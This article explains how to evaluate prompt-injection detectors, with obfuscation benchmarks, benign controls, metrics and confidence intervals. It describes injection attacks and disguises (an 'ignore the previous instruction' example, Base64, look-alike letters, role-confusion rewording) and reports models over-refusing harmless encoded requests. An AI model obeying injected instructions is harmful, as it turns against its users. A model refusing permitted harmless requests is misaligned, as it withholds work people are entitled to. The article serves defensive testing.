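# Evaluating prompt-injection defences: small obfuscation benchmarks and full injection datasets

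## Prompt injection, detectors and the two kinds of test

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into material that the model receives as data, hoping the model will follow them instead of what its user or developer asked for. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. A developer builds a summarising tool with a prompt that asks for a concise summary of the passage that follows. The passage is the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, but someone has added a line at the end telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output the word "Injected." The model outputs only that word. The same attack becomes a security problem if the added line asks the model to send an email or open a file and the software is able to do it.

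Prompt injection works because the tool joins the developer's prompt and the passage into one string. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Today's systems mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, but models do not reliably follow these marks. In August 2026 Willison described experiments on "role confusion" in which researchers reworded injected text to look less like the format a model expects from a trusted source. Average attack success fell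 from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would hardly have noticed the rewording.

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions in. In an indirect injection, a third party plants them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The user is then often the victim, according to the American standards agency NIST (2025). *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, lists a working exploit that extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000, so they are rare in ordinary traffic. Prompt injection still ranks first in the 2026 list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation, according to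 SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, which causes problems in testing. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content the model has learned to refuse. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and the result need not be harmful. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of an attacker forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor. One text can do both, but a jailbreak sent to a model without a developer's instructions is not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. Jacob and colleagues list confusion between the two as a likely cause of false alarms in existing detectors. Damianakis and Psounis also found this confusion in an agent benchmark, where 20 of the 24 attack templates were jailbreaks aimed at safety training.

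### Where detectors sit among the defences

A detector is a filter that labels an input as injection or benign before the model acts on it. The application blocks whatever the detector flags and forwards the rest unchanged. "Benign" here means only that the input contains no injection, so a rude or illegal request can be benign. Some detectors are lists of search patterns, many are classifiers trained on known attacks, and a few use values from inside the protected model. Detectors appeal to developers largely because they can be put in front of an existing model without retraining it. An injection that evades the detector succeeds only if the model then obeys it.

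Some other defences clean the input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses a separate trained model to filter the data before the main model receives it. A detector can also decode text as its first step. The rule-based layer in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) turns look-alike letters back into ordinary ones, decodes Base64 and several other encodings, and then runs 93 search patterns over four versions of each text.

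Developers can also train the model itself to prioritise a system's instructions over the text it reads, as in OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks untrusted text to help the model tell it from instructions.

The remaining approach is to restrict what the system may do, on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions. Meta's "Rule of Two", discussed by Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*, is a simple version for agents, meaning models that act through tools. An unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate with the outside. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change things can do damage even without access to private data. Damianakis and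 Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not solved in any practical sense. A detector is therefore one layer of defence among several, and a fair evaluation measures how much it adds.

### Obfuscation, and why a filter and a model read differently

Obfuscation means rewriting text so that a filter misreads it while a model may still understand it. The simplest methods alter characters, using deliberate misspellings, digits in place of letters, identical-looking letters from another alphabet, or invisible characters in the middle of a word. Others encode the whole text, for example in Base64, a standard way of writing data in plain characters, which turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". Attackers also switch language, split an instruction into pieces for the model to rejoin, bury it in irrelevant text, or write it as computer code. Damianakis and Psounis also count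 plain rewording as obfuscation, because it changes the form and keeps the meaning.

Computers store characters as numbers, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers. A rule that searches for the word "summary" will therefore miss a copy with one Cyrillic letter in it, unless an earlier step converts the letter back. A trained classifier has a related weakness. It was trained mostly on plain English, so an encoded sentence may not resemble anything it learned to flag. The large model behind the filter was trained on far more varied text, including encodings and many languages, and can often recover the meaning. Obfuscation exploits this gap between what the filter can recognise and what the model can read.

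Disguising an injection can also make it easier to detect, however. Language models process text in tokens, chunks that are often whole common words. Encoded text contains few familiar chunks, so it breaks into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this in a filter that measures the average number of characters per token, and reports near-perfect separation of obfuscated prompts from ordinary language. It also compares the filter with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The filter responds to unusual text, whether or not the text contains an instruction. It would flag a Base64 copy of a cake recipe and would probably miss an injection written in plain English.

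The share of attacks that use obfuscation varies widely between sources. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found obfuscation in 5.4% of them. They then labelled a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with live defences, and found it in 69%. The difference suggests that people turn to obfuscation when they have to get past a filter. Their obfuscation category includes rewording, so the 69% is not limited to techniques such as Base64 or unusual alphabets. Of the thirteen publicly disclosed real incidents they examined, only one used obfuscation, or two if a documented variant is counted.

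### Two kinds of test

An obfuscation benchmark is a test set, usually small, that a tester makes by applying such rewrites to a few known attacks. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) lists only five obfuscation variants. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which concerns agents that make payments, checks an input scanner against ten types of disguise, with one entry per type. The scanner caught seven, including look-alike letters and invisible characters. It missed Base64 and URL encoding, and only partly caught instructions split across several fields. An engineer can learn from this that the scanner needs two more decoding steps. The test can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because one entry per type doesn't show how often the scanner would catch other attacks disguised the same way.

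A larger test set can still be narrow. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes 405 attacks obfuscated with digit-for-letter spelling, look-alike letters or invisible characters. The training data for Shire and Kim's own detectors included the same transformations, so, as they note, the set measures those detectors' sensitivity to known disguises and not their resistance to new ones. The set also contains no benign inputs, so it cannot be used to compute a false alarm rate.

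A full injection dataset is a large, varied collection of injections, mostly in plain language, and usually includes benign inputs or whole tasks. The main corpus of PIDS-Bench has 35,000 rows. Shire and Kim held back 3,918 of these for testing, and just under half of those are benign. Jacob and colleagues pair several kinds of injection with ordinary chatbot questions and with the structured requests that applications send. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with many tools, tests the whole system. In the DataFilter evaluation, researchers used 949 AgentDojo instances to measure whether the agent made a malicious call and whether it still finished the user's task.

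"Full" refers more to coverage than to size. The detector evaluation in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses six datasets. The best known contributes only 116 samples, and another contains 339 benign inputs and no attacks. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a much larger corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but they offer it for studying how attacks are built and say it does not replace the original benchmarks.

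Developers can use a small obfuscation benchmark to check whether a particular decoding step works and whether a recent change broke it. A full dataset is for estimating how a detector handles the range of attacks and harmless text it may meet. Results on one kind of test are a poor guide to results on the other. The best of Shire and Kim's own detectors flagged 98.7% of their obfuscated attacks, but it also flagged about 31% of a set of harmless prompts from public sources that touched on security or on instructions to AI systems.

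### The counts behind the claims

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. In this invented example, a tester runs a detector on 50 injections and 200 benign inputs and counts the flags at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Injections flagged (of 50) | Benign inputs flagged (of 200) | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
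| 0.9 | 30 | 2 | 60% | 1% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 49 | 60 | 98% | 30% | 45% |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of injections that the detector flags. At the middle threshold, it flags 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, which at the same threshold is 10 of 200, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Of the detector's 55 flags, 45 were injections, so its precision is 82%.

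Precision depends on the proportion of attacks in the data as well as on the detector. With 2,000 benign inputs instead of 200 and the same 5% FPR, the detector would raise 100 false alarms alongside the 45 correct flags, and precision would drop to 31%. Test sets are often about half attacks, while real traffic has a much smaller share, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to how many alarms will be genuine in use.

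The three rows of the table are three threshold settings of one detector. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The ROC curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. For the detector in the table, joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96, so a randomly chosen injection has roughly a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

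At a 1% FPR, this detector misses 20 of the 50 attacks despite its AUC of 0.96. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use because they would block a third of harmless inputs. Jacob and colleagues instead report the detection rate at a 0.1% FPR, because benign traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. At that rate, their detector caught 65.3% of injections, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

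Announcements of new defences often report much tidier results than this. A typical one reports that the detector caught 40 of 40 obfuscated attacks and flagged none of 40 benign inputs. On those 80 inputs, the detection rate and precision are both 100%, the FPR is 0%, and the AUC is 1 because one threshold separates the two groups completely. The announcement then describes the defence as ready for production.

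## Building a small obfuscation test and deciding what it is for

Developers use a result like 40 out of 40 to back several different claims. In rising order of difficulty, the claims are:

1. The decoder handles the listed rewrites.
2. The detector catches disguised attacks.
3. The detector catches injections in general.
4. The detector lowers the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that make the whole system do what the attacker wanted.
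5. The defence is fit to deploy.

A small obfuscation set can fully support only the claim about the decoder, because it tests that claim almost directly. The tester encodes a sentence, runs the decoder on it, and checks whether the output matches the original. The set can also give limited support to the claim about disguised attacks if it includes the right benign inputs and some disguises that the developers hadn't prepared for.

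It can't support the other three. Few of the benchmark attacks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled were disguised, so a detector could catch all of those and still miss most injections. ASR depends on whether the protected model obeys the injections that get through, which a test of the detector alone doesn't measure. Whether the detector is fit to deploy also depends on false alarms in real traffic, delay, cost, and how attackers respond once it starts blocking them.

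A failure on a small test set is more informative than a success when the claim being tested covers every case. If the decoder garbles one valid Base64 item, it doesn't handle all Base64. Forty successes don't prove that it does, because it may still fail on a string that is encoded twice or broken across lines. A claim like "The detector catches 95% of disguised attacks" allows a few misses, so checking it takes a bigger sample.

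Good results are also worth checking because a broken test often produces them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied tests that send encoded harmful requests to a language model and count how often it refuses. Six of the twelve faults they listed in their own measurements had made the models look safer than they were, and the researchers doubt this is a coincidence. A broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and people rarely look for a bug after a good result. A detector test has the same problem if its software counts a crash or a time-out as a block, so the tester should record "flagged", "passed" and "no result" separately.

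### Choosing seeds and rewriting them

A seed is an original example that the tester rewrites to make several test items. Ten seeds with five rewrites each give 50 disguised attacks. The seeds should differ in what they ask for and how they ask, because ten wordings of "ignore the previous instructions" amount to roughly one attack. It also helps if each seed has a harmless goal that is easy to check, such as making the model print a particular word.

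For indirect injection, the seed instruction belongs inside text the model would plausibly read. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors and appended each injected instruction to an email or a table, because such attacks arrive that way in practice. Biswas argues that scoring the instruction alone does not measure detection of indirect injection. The tester can then rewrite the injected sentence and leave the surrounding document unchanged.

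Before rewriting anything, the tester should run the plain seeds through the detector. If the detector misses a seed in plain text, a miss on the Base64 version can't be attributed to the encoding. For some weeks, Zhang and colleagues made the mistake of computing refusal rates only for encoded text. A model that refuses 99% of harmless encoded requests has a serious problem with encoded text if it refuses 10% of the same requests in plain text, but the encoding has changed very little if it refuses 95% of them in plain text.

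Each injection seed also needs a harmless partner on a similar subject. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small safety filter for Russian and English. Its Russian test sets match harmful prompts with benign ones from the same field, such as drugs with pharmacology. A suitable partner for an injection might be an email that asks a colleague to ignore an earlier message and use the new meeting room. It has the vocabulary of an attack, but its request is addressed to a person rather than the model.

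A script should then apply the rewrites one kind at a time, so that the tester can trace any failure to a single cause. Many encodings need a wrapper, such as a sentence telling the model that the following text is in Base64, and the wrapper can affect results by itself. Zhang and colleagues put the wrapper from an encoded-prompt test around unencoded requests. On the open model Llama-3.1-8B, this alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. On Qwen2.5-7B it made almost no difference (11% and 12%), and the altered characters accounted for the rise in refusals. These figures measure refusals by a model, not flags by a detector, but sending the wrapper with plain text inside it is an easy control to run in either case.

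The details of the script matter too, because a detector that catches one script's version of a rewrite may miss another's. One of the rewrites that Oblakov and colleagues use imitates someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English. The versions of the script that made their training and test data treated a handful of Cyrillic letters differently, and the filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests disguised this way. After they made the two versions agree and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Because they changed more than the script, the mismatch may not explain the whole drop.

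### Checking that a model can still read the result

A disguised attack does no harm if the protected model can't read it, yet a detector that flags it gets credit for stopping gibberish. The tester therefore has to check whether the protected model can read each kind of rewrite.

A model's claim to have decoded the text is not enough evidence that it did. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes small open models that often claimed to have decoded Base64 text and then answered an unrelated question. Mistral 7B answered an encoded request about SQL injection with a recipe for tomato sauce, and one about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. A test that only counted refusals would have recorded these responses as successful attacks.

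Zhang and colleagues screened seven character-level disguises on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All four could usually read look-alike letters, and none could read Base64. Three read the Unicode "mathematical bold" alphabet perfectly, but Mistral 7B couldn't read it at all. Larger models do better but still have limits. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, and concluded that models decode only the methods that occur in their training text. All the models it tested struggled with the medium and hard ciphers. Newer models can probably read more disguises, so the tester should repeat the check whenever the protected model changes. Agents that can run code need particular care because they can use a program to decode text they can't read directly.

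The simplest way to check that the model can read the rewrites is to rewrite some harmless sentences in the same way, ask the model to write them out in plain text, and compare the meaning. Harmless sentences work better here because a model may refuse to repeat an attack even when it can read it. The comparison should allow small errors. Zhang and colleagues at first required an exact match and so counted near-perfect decodings as failures. Rewrites that the model can't read may stay in the test of the decoder, which doesn't involve the model, but they shouldn't count towards any claim about catching attacks.

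### Keeping the versions of a seed together

If developers use some of the data to train the detector or choose its threshold, they have to keep the rest for testing. Splitting the rows at random doesn't work when several rows come from one seed. Suppose each seed has a plain version and five rewrites, and a random 80% of the rows go to training. The chance that none of the other five versions of a given test row are in training is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Almost every test row would then be a variation on something the detector had already seen, so a detector that had only memorised the seeds could score well.

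The remedy is to split by seed. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase and disguised version of an example into the same partition. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) did the same in *CrackedPDFs* with a benchmark of PDF files that contain hidden instructions. They made 29,322 files from 4,983 base documents and kept all versions of each document on the same side of the split. Each seed's harmless partner also has to be in the same partition as the seed. Leaked data can benefit a detector with hand-written rules too, because an engineer who adjusts the rules after looking at the test items has in effect trained on them.

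Splitting by seed doesn't remove clues that the tester adds to every attack. The CrackedPDFs generator wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker so that the authors could confirm it was there. A simple classifier based on word frequencies then scored perfectly on the held-out files, and the marker's words were among its strongest evidence. The authors removed the known markers from the text before training their main detector and treated the perfect score as a warning.

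They also retrained their detectors on randomly shuffled labels, and the main detector's AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.507, about the same as guessing. This is a sensible check for some kinds of leak, but it can't find a telltale marker. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between marker and label, so a detector that relied entirely on the marker would fall to about chance too and pass the check.

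The tester should also hold back whole families of rewrites, so that part of the test uses rewrites the detector wasn't trained or tuned on. With five families, the tester trains or tunes on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each family has been held out once. Each family should cover a whole mechanism. Training on Greek look-alike letters and testing on Cyrillic ones is a weak test, because a step that maps look-alike letters back to ordinary ones could easily handle both. Shire and Kim's obfuscated attacks have a similar limitation, because they reuse rewrites from the training data.

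Results on unseen families vary a lot:

- *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held back four families in turn and reports an average detection rate of 99.98% with no false alarms. These families were different methods of getting a model to reveal its developer's instructions, so all four had the same goal, which may have made the unseen one easier to recognise. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts.
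- The main detector in CrackedPDFs coped with several held-out families. When the hidden message was an acrostic, though, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin.
- Oblakov and colleagues kept an informal rewording out of training. Their filter missed 30.7% of harmful requests rewritten that way, compared with 12.3% across all their rewrites.

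An average over families would hide the acrostics, so it is better to report each family separately.

### When only the attacks are disguised

The most serious fault in small obfuscation tests is usually in the benign inputs. The tester disguises the attacks but collects ordinary sentences for comparison, so every attack is disguised and every benign input is plain. The test then can't show whether a detector recognises injection or only disguise.

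Suppose a rule flags any text that contains unusual characters or a long run of encoded data, without checking whether the text contains an instruction. On a test with 50 disguised injections and 50 plain benign inputs, it has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. The tester then adds 50 injections in plain English and 50 harmless inputs that contain accents, other scripts or encoded data.

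| | Plain | Disguised or unusual text |
|---|---|---|
| Injections flagged | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Benign inputs flagged | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The same rule now catches 50 of 100 injections and flags 50 of 100 benign inputs. Its detection rate and FPR are both 50%, so it does no better than chance. It looked perfect on the original test because that test contained only the top-right and bottom-left cells.

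The gap between the rows, which is the share of injections flagged minus the share of benign inputs flagged, measures how strongly the detector responds to injection. In this example it is zero in both columns. The gap between the columns measures how strongly the detector responds to disguise, and here it is 100 percentage points in both rows. A good detector would have a large gap between the rows and a small one between the columns. The tester should report all four cells, because the overall 50% depends on how many inputs each cell contains. If only 5% of attacks used a disguise, this rule would catch about 5% of attacks.

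Real detectors are rarely this crude, but the same thing happens to them. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes, which are simple classifiers that read an agent's internal values while it works. The usual test of a probe counts moments when the agent has just read injected text as attacks, and other moments from the same runs as benign. The attacks therefore come at predictable points in the conversation, and the injected text makes the agent's input longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

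They then compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in a run without the injection. At the default threshold, the median probe trained in the usual way flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of harmless notices set out in the attack's formatting. Adding cases like these to the training data cut the figures to 17% and 11%. Reducing both kinds of false alarm required both kinds of example. Adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of the formatted notices flagged. Adding only the notices cut false alarms on notices from 96% to 12% but left 37% of the twins flagged. However, in applications that the probes hadn't seen in training, the improved probes caught only 58% of plainly worded attacks at the default threshold, against 95% for the usual ones.

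*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) offers an explanation for how trained defences get this way. Injection datasets contain very regular patterns, such as stock phrases and instructions late in the prompt. If the training data has no harmless text with those patterns, the model isn't penalised for rejecting everything that has them.

Hand-written rules have the same weakness with vocabulary. Shire and Kim's list of keywords and patterns caught 3.5% of the injections in their main test split and flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts about security.

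### Filling the empty cells

Plain injections are easy to get, since the tester already has the seeds. Testers most often leave out disguised benign text. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and two widely used benchmarks of excessive refusal. They found that the attack papers transform harmful text and the refusal benchmarks use benign text in its ordinary form, so neither group includes disguised benign text.

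They then ran the missing test themselves, sending four open models both harmful and harmless requests written in look-alike letters. The models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests, which makes them seem about equally safe, but their refusal rates on the harmless ones ranged from 30% to 99%. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both kinds, so it no longer distinguished between them under this disguise. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test that sent only harmful requests would have ranked Llama slightly above Qwen.

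Oblakov and colleagues applied eight rewrites to both harmful and benign prompts. Their filter wrongly flagged 5.3% of the 450 benign requests before they were disguised, 13.9% of the disguised versions, and 26% of the versions with the wrong-keyboard rewrite. The 5.3% is a fairer baseline than the 1.6% wrongly flagged among all the plain benign requests in the test, because it covers the same requests that were disguised.

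There are two good sources of disguised benign inputs. One is the attacks' harmless partners, run through the same obfuscation script. This gives the cleanest comparison because each attack and its partner then differ only in content. The other is harmless text that naturally looks unusual, such as Polish surnames, a paragraph of Russian, a tracking number or a small Base64 image. People send this kind of text all the time, but they rarely send look-alike letters.

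*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) has a ready-made list that pairs types of disguise with harmless counterparts. The harmless prompts include "Hello World" in Base64, a question about why web addresses write a space as "%20", and a request for help pronouncing Chinese written in Latin letters. Pairs like these need checking for wording that gives the answer away. In the Base64 pair, the risky prompt asks the model to execute the decoded text and the harmless one asks it to display the text, so a detector could separate them by the verb alone.

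A developer might argue for blocking all disguised text because few honest users write in look-alike letters. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this policy, but it is clearly reasonable in some places. For example, a form field for an English product code does not need to accept Base64. A filter used this way restricts input formats, and its developers should describe and test it as a format restriction. The test should measure how much legitimate traffic uses the banned format. Its results would not justify a claim that the filter detects injections.

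The four-cell design also works for features other than disguise. Biswas crossed the wording of an injection (harmful or innocuous) with its setting (standing alone or inside a document). The detectors responded to harmful wording, not to whether an instruction had been injected, and putting the instruction inside a benign document lowered their scores or failed to raise them. An obfuscation test built entirely from harmful-sounding seeds would not reveal this problem.

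### A small set used well

The scanner results in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* show how to report a small test without claiming too much. The full list covers all ten disguises and includes a fix for each gap.

| Result | Disguise | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | Look-alike letters; invisible characters; HTML character codes; full-width Latin letters; prose in other languages; text in code blocks; text in HTML or XML comments | None needed |
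| Partly caught | An identifier split across several fields | Rejoin the pieces before scanning |
| Missed | Base64; URL encoding | Decode before scanning |

The authors say they didn't test compound disguises, such as compressed data inside Base64 or text URL-encoded twice. To catch these, they suggest decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing, and scanning it at every stage.

The four-cell design exposes a weakness in the table. A tick means that the scanner caught the disguised instruction, but the scanner might have recognised the instruction or merely reacted to the odd text around it. A separate stress test used 50 synthetic benign texts, including long product descriptions, store policies, reviews full of emoji, documentation for programmers and prose in several languages. The scanner flagged six of them (12%): two policy texts that set off a rule for Hebrew commands, two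 code samples that mentioned payments, and two tutorials with numbered steps. So at least some of the scanner's success with other languages and code blocks comes from rules that also fire on harmless text of the same kind. The authors expect tuning to bring the rate on real merchants' text down to 2% or less, but they haven't measured this.

### Regression tests, comparisons and gaps

Small obfuscation sets work well as regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The tester freezes the items, writes down the expected result for each one, and runs the set whenever anyone changes the detector, its threshold or its decoding steps. Benign items are expected to pass, so the test also catches changes that make the filter too aggressive. When a disguise gets past the detector in use, the tester adds it to the set. The benchmark released with the payments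 scanner follows this approach. It is described as "a development and regression set, not a held-out test set", because anyone can train on the published items. Each round of items is labelled and never altered after publication, so any reported score refers to a known set.

A small set can also compare two versions of a detector, as long as both are tested on the same items. Only the items on which the versions disagree help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Zhang and colleagues compared an early and a late training stage of Tülu 3, an open model, on 100 harmful requests written in look-alike letters. The two stages disagreed on five requests, and all five went the same way. If the stages were equally good, the chance of this would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so the difference could easily be luck. With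 six out of six, the chance would be about 3%. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, which several rewrites of one seed are not.

The comparison should cover both rows of the four-cell table. In the Tülu case, refusals of harmful requests showed no clear change, only an apparent slight decline from 99% to 94%. Over the same training, refusals of harmless disguised requests fell from 79% to 48%. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 percentage points to 46, a clear improvement that a test without benign items would have missed. Oblakov and colleagues had the opposite problem. Over several rounds of extra training data, each gain in catching disguised harmful requests tended to come with more false alarms on disguised harmless ones, so the detection rate alone would have suggested steady progress.

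When the detector misses something, a small set helps the tester find out why. Suppose the detector catches a seed in plain text but misses the Base64 version. The tester can run the decoder alone and read its output. If the output is wrong, the decoder needs fixing. If it is right, the tester can paste the decoded sentence into the detector. If the detector flags it, then in normal operation the decoded text either isn't reaching the detector or is arriving with so much other material that the score stays below the threshold.

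## How much a small sample can show

The announcement reports 40 catches out of 40 attacks, but another sample of 40 might have given a different count. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. For a detector, that population is every attack of the kind the tester collected, and the underlying rate is the share of them it would flag. A confidence interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the underlying rate for about 95 of every 100 samples.

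### Intervals for a proportion

The textbook interval for a proportion p observed in n items is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For a detector that flags 45 of 50 injections, it runs from 82% to 98%. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, which is where detector results tend to fall. At 40 out of 40, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if 40 attacks had settled the matter. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, describes a better method, the Wilson interval:

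(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed count would not be surprising. It runs from 79% to 96% for 45 of 50, and from 91% to 100% for 40 of 40.

The exact interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. For 45 catches out of 50, it runs from 78% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 45 or more catches would have only a 2.5% chance, and if it were at the upper limit, 45 or fewer would. NIST suggests exact intervals for very small samples or very few failures. Its example is a production line where four of 20 sampled units are defective, which gives a 90% interval of 7% to 40%. Exact intervals are often a little wider than necessary, but the choice between the two methods rarely changes a conclusion.

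### When nothing goes wrong

A clean result has a simpler formula. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is q. The chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound on q is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A detector that catches 20 of 20 attacks may still have a true miss rate as high as 13.9%, or a detection rate as low as 86%. With any higher miss rate, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 20. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless.

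The same formula applies to false alarms, with q as the FPR. For small q, it simplifies to q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of (1 − q) is close to −q. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30.

| Items tested, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
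| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags none of 50 benign inputs may still have an FPR as high as 5.8%, which is a serious problem where almost all traffic is harmless. That figure is a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side and is more cautious. If a detector catches 20 of 20 attacks, the two-sided interval's lower limit is 83%. Either method is fine if the tester states which one they used.

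Carter and Woolson also use the formula to work out how large a sample a study needs. To show an FPR below 1%, a tester needs 299 benign inputs with no false alarms. To show an FPR below 0.1%, the rate at which Jacob and colleagues report their detection results, the tester needs 2,995, again with no false alarms. To support a claim of 95% detection, the tester needs 59 attacks with no misses.

These minimum sizes assume the detector makes no errors in the test. One false alarm raises the required number of benign inputs from 299 to 473, and one miss raises the required number of attacks from 59 to 93. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5%, well below the target, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 299 benign inputs. Unless the detector is far better than the claim requires, the tester should collect several times the minimum.

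Small samples are more useful for ruling things out. If a developer claims that a detector catches 99% of attacks, and the detector misses two of 20, the claim is doubtful, because a detector with that rate would miss two or more only 1.7% of the time. Carter and Woolson give a similar example from medicine. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is now below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but not to call the treatment safe.

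### Why rewrites of one seed are not separate attacks

All of these calculations assume independent items, but rewrites of one seed share its request and often much of its structure. If a detector misses a seed because it doesn't recognise that kind of request, it will probably miss most of the decoded rewrites too.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who share a doctor. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, define the correlation within a cluster, r, as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. At r = 0, it makes no difference which cluster an item belongs to, so every item counts in full. At r = 1, all the items in a cluster give the same result, so testing more than one adds no information.

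The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the sample a study needs. For clusters of m items, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. Suppose there are 10 seeds with 20 rewrites each, and r = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 items give about as much information as 19 independent ones. If the detector catches all 200, the lower bound on its detection rate is about 85%, compared with 98.5% for 200 independent items. This calculation replaces n with the effective sample size, and *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the Wilson formula to surveys in the same way.

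More rewrites of each seed hardly help. With 10 seeds and r = 0.5, five rewrites per seed give an effective size of about 17, and the effective size can never exceed 20 however many rewrites there are. Dividing the same 200 items among 40 seeds, with five rewrites each, gives about 67.

The value 0.5 is an assumption. In education and medicine, r is usually below 0.2, but it can be much higher in language-model tests. Miller compared ordinary standard errors, which measure how much a score would vary between samples, with standard errors corrected for clusters. One test asked 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, which is close to what a rewriting script does. The corrected error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the design effect was about 3.5 and r was about 0.28. On a reading test with around 16 questions per passage, the corrected error was about three times the ordinary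 one, which implies an r of roughly 0.54.

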